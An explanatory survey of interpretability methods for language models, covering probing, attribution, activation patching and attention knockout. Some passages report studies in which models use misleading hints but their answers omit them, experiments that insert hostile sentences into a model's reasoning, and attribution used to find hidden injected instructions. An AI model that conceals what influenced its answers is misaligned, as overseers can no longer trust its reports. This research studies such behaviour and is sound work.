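Suppose a probe could carry out any computation. It could search for the text that produced a vector, as SIPIT does, and then compute whatever the experimenter asked for, such as whether the text contains a prime number of commas. This probe would succeed at every layer, even though the network has probably never computed anything of the kind. The standard measure of shared information, mutual information, has the same weakness. If each input has its own vector, then

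I(property; vector) = I(property; text)

so all layers get the same score, and so does the raw text.

To say anything about the network, the experimenter has to limit the probe. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which contains the enemy's plans in full but is useless to a reader who can't break the code. Its measure depends on a family V of permitted probes:

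I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average of −log₂ p(y | x) that any probe in the family V can reach, and H_V(Y) is the lowest average without access to X. If V contains every possible function, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) is ordinary mutual information.

For example, let a and b be independent random bits, and let the property be whether they differ. A linear probe on the vector (a, b) can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half, so H_V(Y | X) is one bit, the same as H_V(Y), and the usable information is zero. Now suppose a later layer adds the product ab as a third entry. The property equals a + b − 2ab, which is linear in the three entries, so a linear probe can now get arbitrarily close to the full bit, even though the layer has added no information in the ordinary sense, since ab can be computed from a and b.

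Comparing different kinds of probe gives some idea of the form in which a network represents a property. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model's answer will be correct, using vectors computed before the model starts to answer. It scores them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at its high reasoning level, a linear probe reached 0.64 and a probe with one hidden layer reached 0.76, so part of the signal was evidently non-linear. The two kinds of probe did about equally well at predicting how difficult people would find a question.

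Many researchers prefer linear probes because the network's own components start by multiplying the vector by a matrix. If a linear probe can read a property, the next attention head or MLP probably can too.

### A linear probe on an untrained network

Even a linear probe can recover information from a network that has learned nothing. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed pairs of numbers through a fixed random scrambling and then through a small, untrained network with random weights. When the network was about 100 units wide or more, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly. A large set of random combinations of the inputs usually includes some that add up to the original numbers.

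They suggest also running the prediction backwards, from the property z to the vector h:

R²(reverse) = 1 − E‖h − (Wz + μ)‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

The reverse score is the share of the vector's variation that the property accounts for. In a network 1,024 units wide, it was 0.99 after training with a penalty on large weights, 0.78 after training without the penalty, and about 0.2 with random weights. Ordinary probes scored close to 1 in all three cases.

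When Kutluozen and colleagues applied their tests to pretrained vision models, the results fell between the two extremes. A language model's vector carries so much information that no single property could account for most of it, so a low reverse score is expected. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore compare the score with the highest value the same number of factors could reach. For language models, the most practical lesson is probably to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and report both scores.

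### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also succeed by memorising. If "dog" is nearly always a noun, the probe only has to recognise the word "dog" in the vector and remember its tag. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this ability. They drew a random tag C(v) for each word v in the vocabulary and gave every occurrence of the word that tag:

f(x₁, …, x_T) = (C(x₁), …, C(x_T))

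In the control task, "dog" might be tagged as a preposition and "ran" as an adjective wherever they occur. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

For ELMo's first layer, the linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points. A non-linear probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity is only 4.5 points. Because this probe could learn random tags almost as well as real ones, its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer to 10 units, accuracy on the real tags fell only to 97.2%, and selectivity rose to 16.6 points.

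Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their order by accuracy. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective (31.4 versus 26.0). Word identity is harder to read from the second layer, and this alone may explain the lower accuracy.

Control tasks are open to good objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, while a control task gives it the same tag every time. The control task may therefore be easier than the real one for reasons that have little to do with the network. The method also assumes that the model contributes nothing to learning the random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that gets its answers by prompting the language model, and the probe reached 74.5% on random tags. It had the lowest selectivity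 of the probes compared, although other tests in the same paper suggested it was not the worst.

Later work has adapted the idea to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports probes that predict whether a vector from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when the experimenter transplants it into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the labels only among vectors from the same position, which preserves any relation between position and label but removes any other relation between the vectors and the labels. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

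### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to predict the labels as well as how accurately it predicts them. They imagine a sender who has the vectors and the labels and a receiver who has only the vectors, and they count the bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a good probe shortens the message. The receiver also needs the probe, so the total includes the bits needed to convey it.

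One way to include this cost is to send the labels in blocks. The first t₁ labels go without any probe, at log₂ K bits each. Both sides then train the same probe on what they have so far, use it to encode the next block, retrain, and go on until the last block:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i+1 | its vectors)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on all labels up to the end of block i. As an invented example, take eight yes-or-no labels. The first two cost one bit each. If the probe then gives the next two labels a probability of 0.8, they cost 0.32 bits each, and if it gives the last four 0.95, they cost 0.07 each. The total is about 2.9 bits. With random labels the probe never gets past one half, and the total stays at eight. A property that the vectors set out clearly has a short description, because the probe learns it from few examples.

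Voita and Titov applied this to the part-of-speech task with a large non-linear probe. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, but the messages took 96,000 and 515,000 bits, a much larger difference. On the layer below, where ELMo has not yet mixed in any context, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), so selectivity would be negative, but the real tags still had a much shorter description (173,000 bits against 302,000). A second way of measuring description length, which directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave similar results. The conclusions also held across ten different sizes and shapes of probe, whereas selectivity depends heavily on these choices.

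### Varying one thing at a time

None of these measures helps if the training data contain a shortcut. Suppose someone trains a probe for anger on angry and calm messages, and most of the angry ones contain exclamation marks. The probe may detect the punctuation instead, with high selectivity and a short description. To prevent this, the two groups should differ only in the property of interest, with the same punctuation, length and topic, and ideally they should consist of pairs of messages that are identical except for one word. Testing on words that never occurred in training also helps, because the probe can't have memorised their labels.

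Even with careful data, a researcher can't foresee every shortcut, so the next check is to test the probe on a dataset from a different source. Several studies from 2026 found that probes do badly on this check. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested linear and non-linear probes that estimate how well a writer commands a foreign language, using seven models with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters. The probes worked on texts from the collections they were trained on but failed to generalise to a new collection. In the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, linear probes became less accurate after about layer 25 even on the familiar collections, and nothing they learned from those later layers carried over to the new one. The probes probably learned what distinguishes good essays from bad ones within a particular collection, such as their topics or the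 exercises the learners had to do.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) helps explain why probes fail on new kinds of data. Its probes predict whether a model's answer is correct. They could partly separate correct from incorrect answers when training and test data came from the same source, less well when they had trained on all the other datasets, and hardly at all when they had trained on a different kind of task. Yet a new linear probe trained on any one of the datasets did well on that dataset. The information was still there, but the direction that carried it differed from one dataset to the next. This makes it hard to call any one probe's direction the model's representation of correctness, since there would have to be several.

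The problem matters in practice because developers use probes to monitor deployed models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's Gemini models have trouble with long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

### What probes are good for

Probes remain popular partly because they take little computation. The model runs once on each text, and training a linear probe on the saved vectors is a small calculation, so a researcher can try every layer and many properties. More elaborate tools also haven't clearly done better. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites an evaluation in which sparse autoencoders, networks that break a vector down into many features of which only a few are active at a time, did not consistently outperform simple linear methods on probing tasks.

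Probes are also better at ruling hypotheses out than at confirming them. If a linear probe with plenty of varied data does no better than the baseline at some layer, the property is not linearly readable there, and any account of the model that requires it to be linearly readable there is wrong. By the theorem, the vectors still preserve the text, so the probe must fail because the property isn't in a form it can read. Elazar and colleagues go further, claiming that the model can't use a property if a probe does no better than chance. This is too strong if the probe is linear, because an MLP inside the network might still read the property in a non-linear form.

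The tests by Kutluozen and colleagues have the same limit. A low reverse score, or a probe that fails when the drawing style of the pictures changes, rules out the hypothesis that the factors dominate the vector in a linear form, but high scores don't prove it.

### Removing a property

A successful probe shows that a property is represented, but not that the network uses it. To test for use, Elazar and colleagues removed the property from the vectors and measured how the model's predictions changed. They named the method amnesic probing. It starts with a linear probe whose direction w is scaled to length one. Subtracting the part of h that lies along w gives

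h′ = h − (w·h) w

If w is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), then w·h is 2 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6). The probe's score for h′ is zero, as it is for any vector once the direction w is removed, so this probe can no longer tell the vectors apart. A new probe may still predict the label from another direction, so the procedure trains one, removes its direction too, and repeats until a linear probe does no better than always choosing the most common label.

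Removing anything from a vector may do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. Their BERT model predicted words with 94.1% accuracy, which is high because they had not blanked the words out and the model mostly had to reproduce its input. Accuracy fell to 61.9% when they removed coarse part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb, but only to 89.7% when they removed random directions, so by this test BERT uses parts of speech. A probe had identified the beginnings of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, against a baseline of 59.3%, yet removing this information left word prediction at 94.2%, compared with 94.0% on that dataset before removal. The last layer thus represented phrase beginnings, but BERT did not need them there to predict words. Across the six properties they tested, a probe's accuracy did not predict the effect of removal.

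However, repeated removal takes out more than its target. For dependency labels, which mark grammatical roles such as subject and object, it deleted 738 directions from vectors with only 768 entries. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 12.3%, so most of the drop had little to do with grammar.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with two methods that alter the representations less. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average vector of all other classes to the average vector of that class. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property, and here it also needs only one direction per class. The table shows BERT's accuracy in predicting words after each removal and, in brackets, after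 removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy without any removal was 94.1%.

| Property removed | Repeated removal | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech (12 classes) | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |
| Fine part of speech (45 classes) | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Dependency label (41 classes) | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |

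For two of the three properties, repeated removal did less damage than its random control, so it gives no evidence that BERT uses them. The gentler methods do give such evidence, since their random controls hardly changed anything, but they also make the effects look much smaller. Removing coarse parts of speech caused a drop of 21 points with repeated removal and only 4 with LEACE, although a linear probe scored within a few points of the baseline after either method.

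Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then gave the model the correct labels and retrained its final step. Restoring dependency labels raised accuracy to 96.6% when LEACE had been used to remove them, but only to 87.1% when the older method, repeated removal, had been used. This suggests that repeated removal had also destroyed other information, which the labels could not replace.

Even a precise method like LEACE leaves non-linear traces of a property in place. It also removes whatever is linearly correlated with that property. For example, removing a word's grammatical role can remove information about its position in the sentence. The result depends on the layer where the property is removed, too. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last one, so the lack of an effect there doesn't show that the model never used them.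 Removing a property may also produce a vector unlike any that the later layers received in training. Activation patching reduces this problem by substituting a vector from another real run instead of deleting part of the original.

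## Testing which inputs an output depends on

Amnesic probing changes the vectors inside a network. A simpler way to test whether a network uses some information is to keep the network fixed and change one thing in the input. Cheng and colleagues did this by varying only the delay before a question.

### Paired inputs

In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) used paired inputs to test five models that accept both images and text. They asked each model to rate how concrete a word is, from 1 (highly abstract) to 5 (highly concrete), and varied only the picture. The model received no picture, a white image, random noise, a photograph retrieved for the word, or a photograph retrieved for a different word. The question is about the word alone, so the picture should not affect the rating.

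Adding an image changed how closely Qwen2.5-VL's ratings of words matched human ratings. For abstract words, the root-mean-square error was 0.77 with no image, 0.80 with a white image, 0.92 with another word's photograph and 1.07 with the word's own photograph. For concrete words, the word's own photograph reduced the error from 1.14 to 0.82. Seeing a word's own photograph raised the model's ratings, which was wrong for abstract words but often right for concrete ones.

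The extra conditions matter as much as the main comparison, because with only "no picture" and "matching photograph", nobody could tell whether the photograph's content mattered or just the presence of an image. Jiang and colleagues also gave 50 people a similar task, rating how easily a word brings an image to mind. Their ratings also rose with photographs, but without the broad loss of accuracy seen in the models.

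Changing only one thing in a text is difficult. Replacing "Dr Smith" with "Ms Jones" changes both the title and the surname. It may also change the number of tokens, which would shift the position of everything after the name. Several differently worded pairs of texts are therefore better evidence than one.

### Two documents that state the same fact

An experimenter who doesn't know which part of a long prompt to vary can delete one part at a time and measure how much the probability of the original answer falls. This drop is the part's deletion score, or leave-one-out score.

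Deleting one input at a time can fail when two inputs contain the same information. Suppose a user asks on which day a museum is closed, and the prompt contains two documents that both give Monday. Suppose also that the model gives "Monday" a probability of 0.9 if it receives either document or both, and 0.1 if it receives neither. Deleting either document alone doesn't change the probability, so each scores zero, but deleting both lowers it by 0.8.

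The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this by averaging over different starting points. If v(S) is the probability of the answer when the prompt contains the set of documents S, and there are n documents in all, the value of document i is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out. This is the same as adding the documents in every possible order and averaging how much i raises the probability when it arrives. In the museum example there are two orders. Document A adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its value is 0.4, and so is B's. The values always sum to the total change, here 0.8.

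However, Shapley values also have a limitation. Suppose instead that the closing day is the day after the market according to A, and the market is on Sunday according to B, so the model needs both.

| | Either document is enough | Both documents are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability with A only, or B only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability with both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
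| Deletion score of each document | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value of each document | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The Shapley values are the same in both cases, although deleting A has no effect in the first and ruins the answer in the second. To learn what a deletion would do, one has to try it, and documents that may overlap also have to be deleted in groups.

*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that retrieved documents often overlap, because a search program collects them to answer one question. It also notes that exact Shapley values are feasible only for small numbers of documents. Twenty documents have 2^20 subsets, so calculating exact values would require about a million runs of the model.

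*MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the computation needed by changing what it measures. It splits an answer into key points, has a language model score how well each source supports each point, and counts only the best available source for a point. If A supports a point with a score of 1 and B with 0.6, A adds 1 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. Averaged over both orders, A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.3. This may be a fair way to divide credit between publishers, but it measures which sources support the answer, and the model could have produced the answer without using them.

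### Fitting a simple model to random deletions

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls scores of the first kind contributive, because they concern what caused the model to produce a statement, and scores of the second kind corroborative, because they concern what supports it. If a model misreads a sentence in the prompt and therefore states something false, that sentence caused the statement even though nothing in the prompt supports it.

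Their method, ContextCite, estimates contributive scores from a few dozen runs. It splits the context into d parts, usually sentences, and makes random versions of it in which each sentence has an even chance of staying. For each version, it runs the model and records the probability p of the original response. It doesn't generate a new response. It then fits

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

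where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i stayed and 0 if it went. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure, called lasso, penalises the total size of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This suits the problem, because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

For the museum, a fit without the penalty to all four combinations of the two documents gives each document a weight of 2.2 and sets b to −1.1. The formula can only add the documents' effects, so it predicts probabilities of 0.25 with neither document, 0.75 with one and 0.96 with both, while the true values are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9.

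Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure accuracy by deleting further random sets of sentences and comparing the predicted order of the resulting probabilities with the actual order. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders agree completely. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) repeats this test on the same three tasks with Llama 3 8B and two newer models, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B. ContextCite's correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.97. For every model, the correlation was lowest on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. A formula that only adds effects should do worst on such questions. These are good results, but the test favours ContextCite because the method is also fitted to random deletions.

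*AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out deletion, for instance by running the deletions on a smaller model and using its scores to estimate the large model's. The smaller the model, the less closely its scores match those of the large one. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, AttriBoT's correlations were 0.75 to 0.94.

Attribution can also find malicious text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in a model's context. When a hidden instruction changed the response, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential part of the context more than 95% of the time. Such instructions are easy for attribution to find because a single sentence causes most of the change.

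When someone asks about one sentence in the middle of a reply, ContextCite treats the earlier part of the reply as a fixed part of the input. If that earlier part already repeats a fact from a document, deleting the document may have little effect on the later sentence, because the fact is still in the input. Deleting one of two matching documents has no effect for the same reason.

### When the model already knows the answer

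A model may also have learned a fact in training, and deleting text from the input doesn't remove that copy. If the model would answer "Monday" from memory with a probability of 0.9, the deletion scores, Shapley values and ContextCite weights of both documents are zero.

Trinh and colleagues tested how much this matters. They trained models further on a body of cybersecurity text and gave them 1,987 questions, each with three passages from that text and three from outside it. They compared how four attribution methods ranked the passages before and after the extra training. Agreement between the rankings was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a measure where identical rankings score 1 and two random orders of six passages would average about 0.33.

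When the methods were adapted to label each passage as familiar or new to the model, the best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. A user therefore can't tell from a low score whether a passage is irrelevant or merely repeats information the model has already learned.

Trinh and colleagues treat the change in ranking as a failure of the methods, arguing that a passage that supports the answer still supports it after training. This is debatable, because if the model no longer needs a passage, the passage has less effect on the output and its contributive score should fall. The mistake is to infer from a low score that the passage doesn't support the answer.

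The museum problem also appears in their data on a larger scale. Before the extra training, giving Qwen3 32B only the passage ranked first by a method called TracLLM produced 86% of the accuracy gain that the full context produced. Removing that passage from the full context reduced the gain by only 25%, because the other passages could largely replace it.

### Integrated gradients

Deletion needs a new run for every change. A gradient is cheaper, because a single backward pass through the network estimates how the output would respond to a tiny change in every input number at once. But a gradient describes only tiny changes. Let a and b be the "amounts" of documents A and B, from 0 for absent to 1 for present, and let the output be

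F(a, b) = a + b − ab

which is 1 if either document is fully present. At (1, 1), the gradient with respect to a is 1 − b, which is zero, and the same goes for b. This is the failure of single deletions again.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The user picks a baseline input x′ to stand for "no information", and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to the real input x:

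IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

With the baseline (0, 0), the gradient for a at the point (α, α) is 1 − α, which averages one half, so each document scores 0.5. The two scores sum to F(1, 1) − F(0, 0) = 1. The scores always sum to the change in output between baseline and input, a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral by adding up the gradients at 20 to 300 points, and the user can check the approximation by comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output.

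The scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline is (1, 0), a prompt that contains A but not B, then B scores zero because adding it changes nothing. Neither 0.5 nor zero is the true importance of B, since they measure its effect from different baselines. For object recognition in images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline. A black pixel then always scores zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, even if the object in the picture is a black cat.

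For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a vector of zeros in place of each embedding. Neither this vector nor the points on the line between it and the real embedding correspond to tokens, so the method averages over inputs that the network never receives. It can still suggest problems worth checking. For example, they found that the name "charles" pushed a network that classified questions by the kind of answer required towards predicting a yes/no question.

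Jiang and colleagues applied integrated gradients to one case in which Qwen2.5-VL rated the concreteness of the word "nature", which people rate at 2.92. With a white image, the model rated it 3, and the image tokens received 0.2% of the total attribution. With a photograph, the rating rose to 5 and the image tokens' share rose to between 7.8% and 9.9%. The share rose with the error, as expected, but the text still received more than 90% of the attribution, although only the image had changed. An attribution share is therefore a poor guide to how much the answer would change with a different image.

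### Proven limits

Sundararajan and colleagues listed properties that a good attribution method should have and argued that integrated gradients was the natural choice among the methods that have them. Others later found counterexamples to claims that it was the only method with such properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives new sets of conditions that only integrated gradients meets, though meeting them does not show that its scores are useful.

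Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that they may not. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, both qualify. Suppose a user wants to tell from the scores whether a model behaves in one way or another near a given input, for example whether its output rises or falls as one feature increases. Then for any rule the user might apply,

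specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are the rule's worst-case accuracy on each of the two kinds of model. A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, and no rule is guaranteed to do better.

For example, let f(x) = x² − x, with the input at 1 and the baseline at 0. The output is zero at both points, so by completeness the score is zero, even though increasing x from 1 increases the output. The museum example has the opposite error. Document B scores 0.5 from the empty baseline, although the output doesn't depend on b while A is present. The proof generalises this idea. One can give the score any desired value by changing the model's behaviour between the input and the baseline, without changing it near the input.

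The theorem assumes that the feature varies over a range, that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces. Neural networks generally meet the last condition. The proof does not cover features with only two values, such as whether a document is present or absent, although the table above shows a similar ambiguity.

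The result also concerns the worst case over all possible models, so it doesn't establish whether the scores work for models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested trained networks on eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing, both at choosing whether to raise or lower a feature and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and other local methods could do better on tables of data, but every method was comparable to guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times on altered inputs, as in paired tests.

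A more recent preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), concerns correlated features. If two features carry much the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on the first, while another may produce an equally good model that relies mainly on the second. No single ranking of the two features by importance can then be right for both models. This limits general claims about what "models trained on this data" use, but researchers can still test a particular model.

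### Attention weights

Attention weights measure how much each head draws on each earlier position, but not how much that position affects the output. A head multiplies each weight by a value vector, which may be small. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of magnitude 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of magnitude 5 contributes 0.5. After the first layer, the vector at a position also contains information from earlier tokens, so a head that attends to a full stop may be drawing on the content of the whole sentence before it.

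A language model can attend to text without using it in its answer. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025), when a model answered from memory instead of from the supplied text, one of its heads still put most of its attention on the competing answer in the text. Increasing the attention to that answer could make the model switch to it.

Attention weights can still help predict what a deletion would do. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that average attention came close to ContextCite for Llama 3 8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini. AT2, the successor to ContextCite described in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), instead learns how much each attention weight should count from real deletions on many examples. It performs about as well as fitting a new model for every response, with much less computation. The paper still describes attention weights as an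 imperfect proxy, because they miss effects that depend on several tokens together.

### Activation patching

Deleting a document can show that an answer depends on it, but not which parts of the network carry the information. Activation patching can locate those parts by combining two runs of the model. For example, the prompts for the two runs could be "The capital of Peru is" and "The capital of Chile is", assuming they have the same number of tokens. We define m as the model's score for "Lima" minus its score for "Santiago", both taken before softmax. The numbers below are invented.

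1. Run the Peru prompt and save the vectors at every layer and position. Here m is 4.
2. Run the Chile prompt. Here m is −3.
3. Run the Chile prompt again, but replace one vector with the saved vector from the same layer and position of the Peru run. Let the later layers continue from there, and measure m again.

If m is now 2.6, the replacement has recovered (2.6 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.8 of the difference between the two runs. The experimenter repeats the third step for every layer and position. They can also replace the output of one attention head or one MLP instead of the whole residual stream.

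Some results follow from the network's design. Replacing a vector before the country's name changes nothing, because the mask makes those vectors identical in both runs. Replacing the vector at the final position after the last layer fully recovers the other run's output, because the network computes its scores from that vector. The range of layers in which the effect moves from the country's position to the final one is more informative, since heads in those layers probably copy the information across.

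The experimenter can also do the reverse, putting a vector from the Chile run into the Peru run to test whether the model needs the original vector. As with single deletions, replacing one head may change nothing if another head carries the same information. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* found that the conclusions can also depend on how the experimenter alters the prompt and measures the output.

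Patching everything takes many runs. A model with 32 layers of 36 heads has 1,152 heads, and with five token positions that makes 5,760 separate replacements for one pair of short prompts. Attribution patching estimates them all from the two ordinary runs and one backward pass:

change in m ≈ (h_Peru − h_Chile) · ∇m

where h is the vector in question and the gradient ∇m comes from the Chile run. If the difference between the vectors is (0.5, −1) and the gradient is (4, 1), the estimate is 2 − 1 = 1.

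The estimate is poor when the network's response is far from linear. Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens, and the first token's matching score is 8 points higher, which gives it a weight of 0.9997. If patching changes the difference to −2, the weight falls to 0.12. The gradient at the starting point is only about 0.0003, so the formula predicts a fall of 0.003 instead of 0.88. Averaging the gradient over several points between the two runs, as integrated gradients does, reduces the error but takes more computation. It is still sensible to confirm the largest estimates with real patches.

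### Attention knockout

Attention knockout blocks a route between positions without editing the vectors themselves. The experimenter runs the prompt normally and records the probability of the answer, then runs it again while preventing chosen positions from drawing on certain earlier ones. In the second run, the program sets the matching scores between those positions to minus infinity before softmax, so their weights become zero and the remaining weights grow to keep the total at 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which become 0, 0.73 and 0.27 when the first position is blocked. The fall in the answer's probability measures how much the answer depends on the blocked route.

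If an attention knockout stops the final position from drawing on a document directly, that position may still get the same content from the question, whose vectors have already drawn on the document. A knockout that has no effect therefore rules out only the route it blocks. Blocking the document from all later positions in all layers has the same result as deleting it, except that the remaining tokens keep their original positions.

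Because each knockout needs its own run, *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) tries to use attention weights to predict what blocking a region of an image would do. For each region and each stretch of generated text, it averages the attention within every head, which gives 1,152 numbers in a model of the size mentioned above. It then trains an estimator to predict the effect of blocking the region from these numbers, using the results of actual knockouts as training targets.

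### States that never occur naturally

All of these interventions can put the network into a state that no real input would produce. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that if scrambling an image's most important pixels lowers the network's score, the cause may be that the network was not trained on such images. Removing half the sentences from a prompt is a mild case of this problem, and setting an internal vector to zero is a more severe one.

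Even patching, which uses vectors from real runs, can combine them in an unnatural way. In the capitals example, the patched run has "Chile" in its early layers and a vector for "Peru" in a later one. The network might respond through a route it never uses on ordinary text, and the experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the patched component normally produces that response. Other components can also compensate for the change and hide a real dependence.

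One useful control is patching in a vector that should make no difference, such as one from another prompt about Chile with the same layout. If this also lowers the score for "Santiago", replacing the vector is itself disrupting the model. Amnesic probing uses random directions for the same purpose. Keeping the two prompts as similar as possible also helps. Another check is whether changing the input text leads to the same conclusion, since both inputs are then real text.

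### Asking the model

A model's explanation of which inputs it relied on may be inaccurate. The explanation is another output, computed from the prompt and the weights, and nothing in the network's design forces it to match the computation behind the earlier answer. Asking for an explanation is much easier than running experiments, and a good one can suggest what to test, but experiments are needed to check whether it is accurate.

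In the usual experiment, a model answers a multiple-choice question with and without a hint in the prompt that favours one option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the hint changes the answer to C, the model used it, and the experimenter can check whether the model's text mentions it. The run without the hint is needed because the model may choose C unaided. Anthropic researchers ran a well-known version in 2025, and several studies have since used newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

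Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open models questions with misleading hints and collected 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong option that the hint favoured. In 11.8% of these cases, neither the reasoning nor the final answer acknowledged the hint. In more than half of all the cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not, and this share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

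*Lie to Me* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Under OpenAI's rule, the program deletes the reasoning after the final answer, so if the user then asks whether the hint affected the answer, the model no longer receives the passage about the hint.

The percentages depend on how acknowledgments are judged. In *Lie to Me*, a Claude Sonnet judge counted 69.7% of cases as acknowledging the hint, while keyword search combined with a smaller model counted 82.6% of the same cases. The gap was widest, at 43 percentage points, for hints that appeal to someone's opinion. The two studies also seem to disagree about such hints. Young found them the most openly acknowledged, while *Lie to Me* found that hints involving social pressure were acknowledged less than hints involving broken rules.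 Exact rates are therefore hard to compare between studies, but both found many cases in which a hint affected an answer that didn't mention it.

Reading a model's reasoning is clearly better than reading its answer alone, but the reasoning can also influence the model without the model disclosing it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), whose title is its conclusion, tests this by inserting a sentence into the model's reasoning. The sentence might tell the model to leave Einstein out of its answer because pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name or, in an extreme case, because he is human and the writer hates humans. The paper then checks whether Einstein is missing from the answer and whether the model discloses why.

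## How a model recovers letters and words from tokens

Most tokens are longer than a letter, and many are shorter than a word. To count the letters in "strawberry", or to connect the pieces str, aw and berry with a fruit, a network has to recover units that its input doesn't mark. Researchers have studied both problems with probes and activation patching, and have so far explained word recovery in more detail than letter recovery.

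### Spelling out a token

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tested how well four open models with about 7 billion parameters can spell their own tokens. They used the tokens in each model's vocabulary that begin a word and consist of at least five lowercase letters. After three examples, the model had to write out a token's letters separated by spaces, such as "l i b e r t" for "libert". Llama 3 8B spelled 94.41% of its tokens correctly, while Amber, which has a much smaller vocabulary, spelled 58.86% correctly. All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time and the fifth more than 70% of the time.

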